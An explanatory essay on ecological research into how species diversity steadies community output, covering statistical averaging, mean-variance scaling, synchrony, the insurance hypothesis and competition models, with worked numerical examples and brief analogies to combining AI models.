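# Biodiversity and ecosystem stability: experiments, the insurance hypothesis and portfolio effects, and what they imply for diversity among AI models

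## What ecologists mean by diversity and stability

Biodiversity is the variety of living things in a place. One of the better-supported findings about it is that a grassland plot with many plant species produces a steadier total amount of growth from year to year than a plot with few. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Consistently positive effect of species diversity on ecosystem, but not population, temporal stability*, pooled 74 studies of plants, plankton, insects, fish, bacteria and other organisms, and found that the combined output of a community tends to fluctuate less where there are more species. On land, however, individual species tend to fluctuate more in communities with more species.

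When species disappear, average output may hardly change at first, because some of the remaining species often do much the same job, but output can still become less steady. Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, point out that if diversity buffers ecosystems against a varying environment, losing it makes their services less predictable and a major failure more likely. That matters to anyone who has to feed cattle in the worst year. A committee of the Ecological Society of America, several of whose members had argued on opposite sides of the debate, was certain that a stable supply of these services takes more species as the period and the area grow (Hooper, Chapin and colleagues, 2005, *Effects of Biodiversity on Ecosystem Functioning*). Similar questions about steadiness arise for a fishery that draws on many salmon populations, and for a set of AI models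 whose answers are combined into one.

"Diversity" can mean several things. Species richness is the number of species present, regardless of how common each one is. A meadow where one grass makes up nine tenths of the growth can be as rich as one where ten species share it equally. Hooper and colleagues therefore distinguish richness from evenness (how equally the species share the space) and from the range of traits the species have, such as deep roots or the ability to fix nitrogen. Most experiments vary richness because it is the easiest of the three to control, and "diversity" with no further label means richness.

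"Stability" is even more ambiguous than "diversity". Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, separates resistance (how little a disturbance changes a system), resilience (how fast the system recovers) and constancy (how little it varies over time). Theorists have used another meaning, which caused a lot of trouble in the 1970s. The grassland finding is about constancy, which takes some arithmetic to measure.

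### A record of two species

Suppose a plot holds two plant species, and someone cuts, dries and weighs each of them every summer for five years. The numbers below are invented and are in grams per square metre. The community total is the combined weight of all the species in the plot.

| | Species A | Species B | Community total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
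| Year 3 | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Year 4 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Year 5 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Variance | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Coefficient of variation | 28% | 28% | 14% |
| Temporal stability | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Over the five years, species A is 10 grams above its mean, 10 below, 20 above, 20 below and exactly on it. The squared distances are 100, 100, 400, 400 and 0, so the variance is 200. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which converts it back to grams and gives 14.1.

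Ecologists scale variation by the mean, because a swing of 14 grams is large for a species that averages 50 grams but modest for a total that averages 100. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a lower CV means a steadier quantity. Temporal stability is the inverse, the mean divided by the standard deviation. In this plot, the total has half the CV of each species and therefore twice the temporal stability.

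The reason is how the species move relative to each other, which the covariance measures. It is the average, over the years, of species A's distance from its mean multiplied by species B's. In year 4, A is 20 below its mean and B is 20 above, so the product is −400. In year 2 both are 10 below, so the product is +100. The average over the five years is −100. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to +1 and here is −0.5. The two species tend to move in opposite directions, but not every year, since both were below their means in year 2.

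In any year, the total's distance from its mean is just A's distance plus B's. Squaring that sum gives A's square, B's square and twice the product of the two, and averaging over the years gives

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B) = 200 + 200 − 200 = 200.

The same holds for any number of species N:

Var(x₁ + … + x_N) = Σ Var(xᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the second sum runs over every pair of species.

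In words, the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs. The covariances are doubled because each pair counts once in each order. The same rule applies outside biology, to share prices and the errors of forecasting models as well as salmon catches. Covariances matter so much in a large group because there are many more pairs than members. For example, 16 species have 16 variances but 120 pairs.

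If A and B had moved in perfect step, with everything else in the example unchanged, the total's variance would have been 800 and its CV 28%, the same as for one species alone. If their covariance had been zero, the variance would have been 400 and the CV 20%. So a total can be steadier than its parts even when one species doesn't tend to make up for another, as long as the species don't move in perfect step.

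The identity holds whatever the biology, so we cannot tell from its two sums alone which biological processes produced them. Loreau and de Mazancourt warn against inferring causes this way, for instance by taking negative covariances as a sign of competition and crediting competition with the stability. In their model of competing species, stronger competition often makes the species fluctuate less in step, but it also makes each of them fluctuate more widely. When the species differ only in how they respond to the environment, these two effects cancel exactly in the total.

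### From Elton to May

The idea that diversity makes nature more stable is older than any of these measurements. In its best-known statement, *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, the Oxford zoologist Charles Elton (1958) argued that the balance of simple communities is "more easily upset than that of richer ones", with more violent swings in animal numbers and more invasions. His six lines of evidence included mathematical models of one predator and one prey, which oscillate without any outside shock, and laboratory populations of two such species, which tend to end with one or both extinct. He also noted that small islands, which have few native species, seem especially open to invaders. Pests break out mostly on cultivated land, whereas foresters from the tropics had told him that they had no insect outbreaks at all.

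The sixth line comes from orchards and is the most concrete. Growers sprayed DDT, partly to control the codling moth. It killed the insects that eat the European red mite but not the mite itself, which then became abundant in orchards all over the world. In Essex, where at least 45 species prey on the mite, neglected orchards had very few red mites.

Most of this is weak evidence for an effect of diversity. Islands and continents differ in many ways besides their number of species, as do wheat fields and forests. Elton knew this, and wrote that a short summary "can really only introduce a point of view, not prove it". Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) report in *Foreword to Chapter Eight*, in the annotated edition of the book, that he later gave up the claim about tropical forests when more data came in.

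MacArthur (1955) had already stated the idea more exactly in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*. He called a community stable if an abnormal number of one species has little effect on the others. He reasoned that this depends on how many routes energy can take through the food web, from plants to top predators. A predator with several kinds of prey can switch when one becomes scarce, and a glut of one prey species spreads over several predators. His measure is S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of energy that follows route i. A web with a single route scores zero, and one with four equally used routes scores log 4. The score rises with the number of feeding links, and with the number of species if each keeps the same number of prey. MacArthur chose the formula because it matched his intuition about stability, so it could not be used to test that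 intuition. It also does not measure a community total.

In 1973 the theoretical ecologist Robert May published a book of mathematical models that suggested instead that diversity makes communities less stable. In the central model, each of S species would return to its usual numbers by itself after a disturbance. Any two species interact with probability C, and the strength of each effect is drawn at random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As the Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology group, summarizes the result, the system is almost surely stable when σ√(SC) is below 1 and almost surely unstable when it is above 1. With σ at 0.5 and a fifth of all pairs interacting, the limit is 20 species. More species, more interactions or stronger interactions all push a community towards instability.

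In May's model, a community is "stable" only if every population returns to its old level after a small disturbance. If one drifts off, the community fails the test, even if the others make up the difference and the total barely changes. The result also depends on drawing the interactions at random. According to the later analysis in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, links between predators and prey are stabilising, while competition and mutual benefit are destabilising, and food webs of predators and prey can be stable at any size if the pairs are tightly coupled. May's model is therefore a poor description of any particular lake or forest, but it refuted the assumption that complexity mathematically guarantees stability.

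Ecologists largely dropped the subject. Daniel Goodman's 1975 review of more than 200 papers found little support for Elton's hypothesis. Samuel McNaughton objected in 1977 that evidence, not theory, should decide the matter, but there was little evidence to set against the mathematics. According to Tilman, Isbell and Cowles (2014), in *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning*, May had already added a suggestion to the second printing of his book, in 1974, that properties of the whole ecosystem could be steadier at high diversity even while single populations were less steady. Hardly anyone took up the idea for two decades.

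Field data now give some support to both halves of that suggestion. Xu and colleagues found the steadier totals. In *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities*, Pan, Hautier and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 8,000 permanent vegetation plots on five continents and found that individual populations were less stable where there were more species. This negative relationship appeared when they weighted species by abundance, so that the dominant plants counted most, but not when every species counted equally.

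Ecologists returned to the question in the 1990s, when concern about extinction led them to ask how ecosystems would function with fewer species. By then, the question concerned totals, such as the combined growth of all the plants in a plot. In 1994, David Tilman and John Downing reported that species-rich grassland at Cedar Creek in Minnesota had withstood a drought better than species-poor grassland. The first replicated field experiments followed within a few years.

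### Three explanations and how to test them

Ecologists have proposed three main causes for the steadier totals. The first is statistical averaging, the smoothing that occurs in any sum whose parts do not fluctuate in perfect step, whatever the biology. The second is that species respond differently to the same weather. Weather that harms one species may spare or favour another, which insures the community against conditions that would ruin any one of them. The third is overyielding, in which a mixture grows more than expected from how its species grow alone. This raises the mean, which lowers the CV unless the fluctuations grow in proportion.

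All three can operate in the same plot, and ecologists disagree about how much each contributes. The first two overlap, because species that respond differently to the weather are one reason the parts of a community do not rise and fall together.

Mathematical theory can show whether a proposed cause would produce an effect, and under what assumptions. Loreau and de Mazancourt's work on competition is a good example, because it contradicted a conclusion many ecologists had found obvious. The size of an effect in an actual meadow depends on quantities that ecologists have to measure in the field, so a model alone cannot establish it.

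Experiments can establish that diversity is the cause, but they must separate the number of species from their identity. A plot with clover may differ from a plot without it for reasons unrelated to how many other plants are there. Tilman therefore fills each plot by a separate random draw from one pool of species and compares the averages of many plots. Every species is equally likely to turn up in a given plot, so across many plots no level of richness favours particular species. However, species do not disappear from real pastures at random, and Hautier and van der Plas (2022), in *Biodiversity and Temporal Stability of Naturally Assembled Ecosystems*, give this mismatch as the first reason why critics doubt that the results apply to managed land.

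Long-term field records describe real communities and the species losses that actually occurred, but richness in these records varies along with soil, rainfall and other differences between sites. Statistical adjustment can account only for the differences researchers measured. Tilman rules out any inference about diversity from broad gradients such as latitude, along which climate, soils and the species themselves all change together.

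In the data that Xu and colleagues assembled, experiments and observational studies both show steadier community totals with more species, with no detectable difference between the two kinds of study. They disagree about single populations, which were less stable in the experiments when there were more species but more stable in the observational studies.

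## How pooling species smooths the total: statistical averaging

Statistical averaging assumes the least biology of the three explanations. Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998) argued in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* that ecologists should therefore expect steadier totals in richer communities almost everywhere. Most studies had measured stability by how much a total, such as plant biomass, varied over time. Doak and colleagues wrote that stability measured this way "will essentially always rise with species diversity".

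If so, the grassland finding by itself is weak evidence about how species affect one another. Tilman, whose grassland they had used as a test case, disputed the word "always". The disagreement depended on how much less a population varies when it gets smaller.

### Splitting one total among many species

Suppose a plot supports an average of m grams of plants, however many species share it. One species growing alone has a standard deviation of s, so its coefficient of variation, CV(1), is s/m. Now let k species share the plot equally, so that each averages m/k. Assume that a species still fluctuates by the same percentage when it is rarer. Its standard deviation is then s/k and its variance s²/k², which amounts to assuming that variance scales as the square of the mean. Assume also that the species fluctuate independently, so that all the covariances are zero. The total's variance is then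 k × s²/k², or s²/k, and its mean is still m. Therefore

CV(k) = CV(1)/√k.

If one species alone has a CV of 40%, four species together have a CV of 20% and sixteen have 10%. Adding the first three species halves the variation, but halving it again takes twelve more.

Some experiments come close to this curve. *Biodiversity and the stability of ecosystem functioning*, by Griffin, O'Gorman and colleagues, describes one in which Dang and colleagues varied the number of fungal species decomposing material in small experimental streams from 1 to 16. The average decomposition rate did not change with the number of species, but the rate became steadier as the number rose, much as averaging alone would predict.

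Doak and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to Tilman's grassland and concluded that averaging might explain a substantial part of its steadiness. They acknowledged that the strength of the effect depends on how evenly abundance is spread among species and on whether species fluctuate together, and both factors turn out to matter a lot.

### Why halving a population need not quarter its variance

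Tilman, Lehman and Bristow replied in *Diversity-Stability Relationships* (1998). They agreed that averaging occurs and named it the portfolio effect, after the principle in finance that a mixed set of investments is less volatile than a single one. (Other ecologists use the name more widely, for any reduction in variability that comes from having many populations.) But they objected to the square law, under which a population that falls to half its size has a quarter of the variance, and so still varies by the same percentage. This has to be true when only the units change, for example from plants per hectare to plants per half-hectare. But when competitors halve a population, its variance may fall by less than three quarters, because the population itself has changed and not just the units.

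They therefore let the variance equal c × (mean)^z, where c is a constant and z is a number that ecologists have to measure. The other assumptions stay as before, and the steps are short:

1. One species alone has mean m and variance c·m^z.
2. When k species share the plot equally, each has mean m/k and variance c·(m/k)^z.
3. The species are independent, so their variances simply add up, to k·c·(m/k)^z = c·m^z·k^(1−z).
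4. The total's mean is still m, so the ratio of the two CVs is the square root of the ratio of the two variances:

CV(k)/CV(1) = k^((1−z)/2).

Diversity lowers the CV only if z is greater than 1. At z = 1 it makes no difference, and below 1 it raises the CV. The square law is the case z = 2, where the CV again scales as one over the square root of k.

Tilman gives two cases where z is 1. One is the Poisson model, in which individuals turn up independently of each other and the variance of a count equals its mean. A plot that averages 100 plants then has a variance of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a CV of 10%. If the plot instead holds two species that average 50 plants each, each species has a variance of 50 and a CV of 14%, but their total still has a variance of 100 and a CV of 10%. Dividing the plants into two species doesn't make the total steadier, because it already averages over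 a hundred independent plants.

The other case is logistic growth, in which a population grows towards a ceiling, K, that its habitat can support, while random changes in the environment disturb it. Here z depends on how the populations grow, so mathematics alone cannot determine it. If a population N changes at the rate N(K + noise − N), a species with a low ceiling also returns to it slowly. The same noise then makes the rarer species vary by a larger percentage, and z is 1. If the rate is instead N(1 − N/K + noise), all species recover equally fast whatever their ceilings, so each population is a scaled copy of every other and z is 2.

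Field estimates mostly fall between the two. Tilman, Lehman and Bristow found values of about 1.2 to 1.4 at Cedar Creek, and a later experiment there gave 1.60. Tilman also cites British insect records in which z averaged 1.8 for 97 aphid species and 1.5 for 263 moth species. The table gives the consequences for a plot that sixteen species share equally, as multiples of the CV of one species growing alone.

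| z | CV of each species in the mixture | CV of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.22 | 2.95 | 0.74 |
| 1.6 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The middle column shows why the benefit shrinks when z is below 2. Averaging over sixteen independent species always divides their CV by four, but with z below 2, each species also becomes more erratic as it becomes rarer. At z = 1, this cancels the whole gain. At z = 1.22, near the low end of the Cedar Creek range, sixteen species lower the CV by about a quarter, compared with three quarters under the square law. Doak and colleagues were right about the direction of the effect in that grassland, but the square law greatly overstates its size.

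The same column helps explain why single populations can be less steady in richer plots while the total is steadier. Both happen when z is between 1 and 2, even if a species harms others only by taking up some of their space.

Griffin and colleagues list two values of z below 1, 0.83 and 0.85, from rock-pool microbial communities given medium or high levels of nutrients. At these values, the formula predicts that the total for eight species will be nearly a fifth more variable than one species alone. The totals did not become more variable, but the chapter is inconsistent about whether they became more stable, since one table records a stabilising effect at both nutrient levels and another records no effect. The richer communities also produced more biomass, which probably offset the low z.

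Tilman extended the formula to cover that possibility by having each species in a mixture average m/k^x instead of m/k. The total stays the same when x is 1, and the mixture overyields when x is below 1. The ratio of the CVs becomes k^((1−xz)/2 − (1−x)). If sixteen species together produce twice as much as one, x is 0.75. With z at 1.22, the total's CV is then 0.56 of the CV of one species alone, compared with 0.74 without overyielding. Even at z = 1, where averaging alone doesn't lower the CV, the ratio falls to 0.71, because the mean doubles while the standard deviation grows by only about 40%.

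### Species that share good and bad years

So far the species have been independent, but plants in one meadow have the same rain and the same frosts. Suppose that every pair of species has the same correlation r, and go back to the square law, z = 2. Each species has variance s²/k², so each pair has covariance r·s²/k². There are k variances and k(k−1)/2 pairs, and each pair counts twice. The total's variance is therefore (s²/k²) × [k + k(k−1)r], which gives

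CV(k) = CV(1) × √[(1 + (k−1)r)/k].

As k grows, the fraction under the square root approaches r, so if r is positive, the CV cannot fall below CV(1) × √r, however many species there are.

| Number of species | CV of the total when r = 0 | CV of the total when r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.55 |

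A correlation of just 0.3 between species takes away most of the benefit of the later species, even though two species with that correlation would often move in opposite directions. A meadow with an unlimited number of such species would be no steadier than one with three or four independent species. An equivalent limit applies to AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

Real communities seem to follow this pattern. Thibaut and Connolly (2012), in *Understanding diversity–stability relationships*, found two studies that had measured how synchrony changes with the number of species. Their measure of synchrony runs from 0, when the total never changes, to 1, when all species are perfectly correlated. With equal variances, it is the fraction under the square root above. In experimental grasslands, synchrony fell from about 0.55 with two species to about 0.1 with sixty, close to what the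 formula gives for a constant correlation of 0.1. In the other study, it fell from about 0.6 with two species to 0.3 with eight, which matches a correlation of 0.2. Even these small correlations keep the CV from falling below about 32% and 45%, respectively, of its value for one species.

High correlations can remove the effect. Thibaut and Connolly report that species in patches of boreal forest were strongly positively correlated with one another, and that in richer communities both the individual species and the total varied more. Griffin and colleagues report that in 64 years of records from conifer forest in California's Sierra Nevada, stands with more species did not grow more steadily. They suggest that there were too few species, at most four, and that these responded too similarly to environmental changes.

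Correlations can also be negative, though in a large community the average cannot be very negative, because a third species cannot be the opposite of two species that are already opposites of each other. For k equally variable species, the average correlation r cannot be lower than −1/(k−1), since the variance of their total cannot be negative. For sixteen species, this limit is about −0.07. Small negative values still have large effects. If r is −0.05, the total for sixteen species has a CV of 0.125 times that of one species, half of what independence would give. In a species-rich meadow, the average correlation may therefore be barely distinguishable from zero even when species make up for each other's losses.

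Correlation can also break the simple rule that diversity stabilises whenever z exceeds 1. Thibaut and Connolly show that the rule depends on a particular combination of simplifying assumptions. More generally, they show that the total's CV equals the average species CV, weighted by abundance, multiplied by the square root of synchrony. Synchrony levels off as species are added, but when z is below 2, the species' own CVs keep rising as each gets rarer. With z = 1.5 and a constant correlation of 0.1, the total's CV falls to 0.78 of its single-species value at eight species, then rises again and exceeds that value before the community reaches 100 species.

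It is doubtful whether real communities would do this. A correlation that stays constant while populations shrink is hard to square with the reason small populations are erratic, which is largely chance in individual births and deaths. That kind of chance is independent from one species to the next, so it should weaken the correlations as species become rarer. Loreau and de Mazancourt criticise mean-variance scaling for hiding such mechanisms, and their own model keeps the two sources of variation apart. For species that are alike except in how they respond to the environment, it gives

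CV² = E × (1 + (k−1)r)/k + D/B,

where E is the contribution of environmental changes, D that of chance births and deaths, B is total biomass, and r is now the correlation between the species' responses to the environment. The first term shrinks as species are added, down to a floor of E × r. The second depends only on how much biomass there is, for the same reason that a hundred independent plants gain nothing from having two names. For a single population, the environmental part of the variance grows as the square of the mean and the part due to chance grows in proportion to it. A mixture of the two would produce a z between 1 and 2, which is where most of the measured values lie. In this model, adding species never makes the total less steady as long as total biomass does not fall.

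### When one species dominates

Species in a meadow rarely have equal shares of total abundance, and unequal shares weaken the averaging effect. If species are independent and follow the square law, the total's CV is CV(1) × √(Σpᵢ²), where pᵢ is each species' share of total abundance. With sixteen equal shares, the square root is 0.25. If one species has half the abundance and the other fifteen split the rest equally, it is 0.52, about the same as for four equal species. If one species has nine tenths of the abundance, it is 0.90, so the other fifteen reduce the CV by only a tenth.

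Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics*, use a more general form of the same sum, in which pᵢ is a species' share of the summed standard deviations. Averaging therefore works best when species fluctuate by similar amounts, and a common but very steady plant reduces the benefit less than its abundance would suggest. In all their grassland data, the benefit from averaging grew more slowly than the square root of the number of species, because fluctuations were less evenly distributed among species in richer communities.

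Dominance doesn't always make a total less steady. Thibaut and Connolly point out that when z is below 2, abundant species have lower CVs than rare ones, so the species that dominates a community is also one of the steadier ones. If all the species are independent and follow the same scaling law with z above 1, this only reduces the loss from unevenness. It can outweigh the loss if the dominant species is steadier than its abundance alone would predict, and some field data suggest that dominant species often are. Correlations can also reverse the result. If most species rise and fall together and one moves against them, the total is steadiest when that one species is unusually common. *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities*, a 2026 study, treats steady dominant species and the accumulation of species as separate routes to a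 steady total.

### Is "merely statistical" an objection?

Doak and colleagues concluded that steadier totals in richer communities are not proof that species interact, because averaging can steady the total even when they do not. Ecologists should first calculate how much steadiness to expect from averaging alone, and then ask whether interactions add to it or subtract from it.

Tilman made this kind of comparison with his own data from 207 plots in four fields at Cedar Creek. The summed covariances were negative on average, at about a fifth of the size of the summed variances. This suggests that species made up for one another, but it could explain why richer plots were steadier only if the covariances became more negative as the number of species rose. They did so in one field and became less negative in the other three, while the summed variances fell with richness in all four. Tilman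 largely conceded the point, concluding that the portfolio effect was the stronger cause, as Doak and colleagues had suggested.

The comparison is cruder than it looks, because competition changes the variances as well as the covariances. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate averaging from compensation by comparing each real community with an imaginary one whose species have the same variances but fluctuate independently. Averaging is the imaginary community's gain in stability over one whose species all move in perfect step, and compensation is any further gain in the real community. At nine grassland sites in the United States, averaging rose strongly with the number of species, while compensation showed no significant relationship with it. The definition of averaging nearly guarantees the first result, so the second is more informative. However, the plots were small, which makes chance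 births and deaths matter more, and Zhao and colleagues expect that compensation could be more important over larger areas.

They also analysed two experiments at Cedar Creek. In one of them, BioCON, averaging also increased with the number of species, but the individual species became so much less steady that the total was no steadier in the richer plots. This result casts doubt on the "inevitability" of more species making the total steadier.

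Tilman defends the portfolio effect as a real cause of stability, whatever its origin. A rancher whose pasture varies less from year to year is equally secure whether the reason is competition or statistical averaging. The averaging also depends on biology. Tilman points out that interactions within and between species determine z, and they also help determine which species are common. Griffin and colleagues go further and reject the division into statistical and biological causes. Species fluctuate out of step because they respond differently to their environment. If a thousand species responded identically, pooling them would smooth out only the variation from chance births and deaths.

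Ecologists still use these terms inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues contrast averaging with compensatory dynamics, while *Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities* (2026) treats averaging as a form of compensatory dynamics.

Doak and colleagues were right about what a steady total can prove, but their point is no reason to discount the steadiness. Its cause still matters for prediction, because averaging lasts only as long as species keep fluctuating more or less independently. Low correlations in the past don't guarantee low correlations in a drought worse than any on record. To predict what would happen in such a drought, we need to know why the species responded differently before.

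## The insurance hypothesis: species that respond differently to their environment

A drought that stunts a shallow-rooted grass may barely affect the deep-rooted herb beside it. According to the insurance hypothesis, diversity protects an ecosystem's functioning because species respond differently to changes in their environment.

Ecologists had held this idea informally for years before Yachi and Loreau turned it into a general model in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment* (1999). In the model, differences in how species respond to their environment make a community's productivity vary less over time, which Yachi and Loreau call buffering. Under stronger assumptions, these differences can also raise average productivity, which they call the performance-enhancing effect.

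### The average species or the best one

Yachi and Loreau give each species a productivity between 0 and 1 that changes at random with the environment. They assemble communities by drawing species at random from a pool, as many experimenters do. A community's total productivity depends on how its species affect one another, and Yachi and Loreau work out two extreme cases. In "equivalence", the species don't affect each other, and the community produces the average of their separate productivities. In "dominance", the species that does best in the current conditions takes over, and the community produces what that species would.

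Suppose the species respond independently and every productivity between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under equivalence, the community's mean productivity stays at 1/2 and its variance is 1/(12k) for k species. Under dominance, the community's productivity is the highest of k random draws, which has a mean of k/(k+1) and a variance of k/[(k+1)²(k+2)].

| Number of species | Mean, equivalence | CV, equivalence | Mean, dominance | CV, dominance |
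|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 58% | 0.50 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 41% | 0.67 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 29% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 18% | 0.91 | 9% |

In the equivalence columns, adding species makes the total steadier but doesn't raise its mean, because the only effect is statistical averaging. Under dominance the mean rises too, because a larger set of species is more likely to include one that does very well that year.

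Buffering therefore requires only that the species' responses are not perfectly synchronized. The performance-enhancing effect also requires a process that favors whichever species is currently doing well, such as competition for a single scarce resource. Yachi and Loreau expected real communities to lie between the two extremes, and noted that even a slight tendency to favor the better-performing species raises the mean. They cite competition experiments in which a mixture of two plants often yielded about as much as the better of the two alone.

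The best species also has to change with the conditions. If species A always produces more than species B, adding species like B to a plot of A gains nothing under dominance, no matter how many are added. The benefit depends on the variety of responses, which can be much smaller than the number of species. If a pool holds only two types, each doing well exactly when the other does badly, a community with both types has a mean productivity of 0.75, whether it contains two species or a hundred.

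The model also gives a rough idea of how many species are enough. If each species flips at random between producing nothing and producing the maximum, five species reach 97% of the maximum on average and ten reach 99.9%. If species vary less, it takes more of them to get as close. Yachi and Loreau conclude that a community of highly variable species could lose most of them with little effect and then decline abruptly, while a community of steadier species would decline gradually. They speculate that the first kind is typical of temperate regions and the second of tropical ones. The steadier community also has less output to lose in the model, because if every species produces about half the maximum in any weather, the best of a hundred produces hardly more than the best of ten.

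In the dominance case, the model's fixed maximum exaggerates how much adding species stabilizes productivity. With many species, the most productive one is nearly always close to the maximum, so the total hardly varies. If productivity instead followed a bell curve with no maximum, the best of sixteen species would still have about 30% of the variance of one species, compared with 4% in the model.

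There is some evidence for both effects. *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance in Marine Bacterioplankton* describes an experiment that exposed communities of marine bacteria to fluctuating conditions. The more diverse communities had higher average production and less variable production, but the experiment did not test whether the bacteria had different environmental preferences. *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places* analyzes an 18-year grassland experiment and attributes 19% of diversity's net effect on production to changes in which species did well across times and, to a lesser extent, places. In *Biodiversity as insurance*, Loreau, Barbier and colleagues recommend separating the effects on the mean and on variability, since ecosystem managers may have to trade one off against the other.

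### A model with competition and population growth

Yachi and Loreau's species have no populations that grow and shrink. Loreau and de Mazancourt built a model that does include population growth, which lets them vary competition and the responses to the environment separately. In its simplest version, all species are alike except in how they respond to the weather. The growth of each species, measured as the change in the logarithm of its biomass from one year to the next, is

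g × [1 − (own biomass + b × combined biomass of the other species)/K] + weather + chance.

Here g is the species' maximum growth rate, K is the biomass it would reach alone, and b is the strength of competition. If b is 0, the species do not compete, and if b is 1, a gram of another species limits a species' growth as much as a gram of its own. The model keeps b below 1 so that the species can coexist. "Chance" again means random variation in individual births and deaths.

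For small fluctuations, this leads to the formula for the total's CV given earlier, now with the growth rate written out:

CV² = (φ × W + C/B) / [g(2 − g)],

where W is the variance that the weather causes in a species' yearly growth, C measures the variance due to chance, and B is the average total biomass, which equals kK/[1 + (k−1)b]. The remaining symbol, φ, is the synchrony of the species' responses to the environment, which depends as before on the average correlation r between them:

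φ = [1 + (k−1)r]/k,

For example, suppose g is 0.5, W is 0.01, K is 1,000 grams and C is 1 gram. With one species, synchrony (φ) is 1 and biomass (B) is 1,000 grams, so CV² is (0.01 + 0.001)/0.75 and the CV is 12.1%. With four species, r at 0.2 and b at 0.5, synchrony falls to 1.6/4, or 0.4, and biomass rises to 1,600 grams, so the CV falls to 7.9%. If the four species responded identically, the CV would be 11.9%, so nearly all of the benefit in this example comes from their different responses.

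Loreau and de Mazancourt identify three main ways in which diversity can steady a total. The most dependable is differing responses to the environment, which always help. Weaker competition also helps in most cases. If the four species didn't compete at all, their biomass would be 4,000 grams and the CV would fall a little further, to 7.5%. This increase in biomass is called overyielding. In this model it reduces only the variation due to chance, so it should matter most in small plots such as those in many experiments.

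Third, species can differ in how fast they recover. After a frost that damages two species equally, one may regrow within a year while the other takes five, so they are out of step. Loreau and de Mazancourt found this less powerful. Recovery is most effective when the growth rate g is close to 1, since lower values bring a population back too slowly and higher ones make it overshoot. A mixture of fast and slow species is therefore seldom steadier than one in which every species has a growth rate near 1.

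### Does competition produce the compensation?

Many ecologists had expected competition itself to keep the total steady. When one species has a bad year, its competitors can use the water, light and nitrogen it leaves unused, and their extra growth makes up for the loss.

Tilman supported this argument with a simulation in which plants compete for one resource while the temperature fluctuates, and each species competes best at a different temperature. As the number of species rose from one to twelve, the variance of total biomass fell more than twentyfold, while individual species became about a third less steady. The summed covariances were negative at every diversity level above one species, as expected if species made up for each other's losses. Tilman and Lehman got similar results from two other models of competition.

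However, the species in this simulation compete and grow best at different temperatures, so the result doesn't show which of the two steadies the total. Loreau and de Mazancourt could change the strength of competition without changing how species respond to the environment. In their symmetrical model, stronger competition didn't make the total any steadier.

To see why, suppose two species respond independently to the weather, with g = 0.5 and W = 0.01, and chance has no effect. A disturbance can change their total or how that total is split between them.

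1. If the total is too high, both species are crowded and shrink, and half of the excess disappears each year. This rate is the same at any strength of competition. With stronger competition, each extra gram slows growth in both species, but both species are also rarer, and the two effects cancel exactly.
2. If one species is 10 grams above its usual level and the other 10 grams below, the total is normal. Without competition, each species corrects itself at the usual rate, and half of the imbalance disappears each year. With b at 0.8, the first species' surplus fills most of the room that the second has left, so little pushes either of them back. Only about 6% of the imbalance disappears each year.

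Under strong competition, one species can therefore stay common for years while the other stays rare. The CV of each species doubles, from 11.5% to 23%, and the correlation between their biomasses falls from 0 to −0.75. This negative correlation looks like compensation, but it only offsets the larger swings that competition itself added, so the total's CV stays at 8.2%.

Once chance births and deaths are included, competition makes the total slightly less steady, because it reduces the total biomass. It destabilizes the total more when the species also differ in other ways. In one simulation by Loreau and de Mazancourt, two species had different growth rates and values of K. Adding strong competition lowered the correlation between them from 0.02 to −0.74 but raised the total's CV from 2.8% to 4.3%.

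Ives, Gross and Klug reached a similar conclusion in *Stability and variability in competitive communities*. They found that neither competition nor the number of species affects the variability of the total by itself. More species help if they bring a greater variety of responses to the environment. Tilman later accepted this reading of his own models as a co-author of *Predicting ecosystem stability from community composition and biodiversity* (de Mazancourt, Isbell and colleagues, 2013). According to the paper, differing responses probably caused the steadier totals in his and Lehman's simulations, because species with different favourite temperatures also respond differently when the temperature changes.

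Competition can still steady the total if it lets a naturally steady species dominate an erratic one, or if it ties a species with large population cycles to a slow-growing one. When Loreau and de Mazancourt simulated communities whose species differed in every respect, weak competition among a few species steadied the total more often than not. The share of communities it destabilised grew as they added species or strengthened the competition. Hallett and Suding (2015) note that observational studies, unlike the theory, point to a stabilising effect of competition. They suggest that the effect depends on whether the environment varies in the resources that plants compete for or in other conditions.

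Yachi and Loreau's dominance case, in which the total is steadier when the best species wins, also seems to contradict the symmetrical model, but the two assume different kinds of competition. In the dominance case, the favoured species changes with the weather and takes over at once. In the symmetrical model, competition is equally strong in all weather, and one species needs years to replace another. Tilman's simulation is closer to the dominance case because competitive ability depends on temperature. Competition may therefore help a community benefit from differences between its species, but it cannot substitute for those differences.

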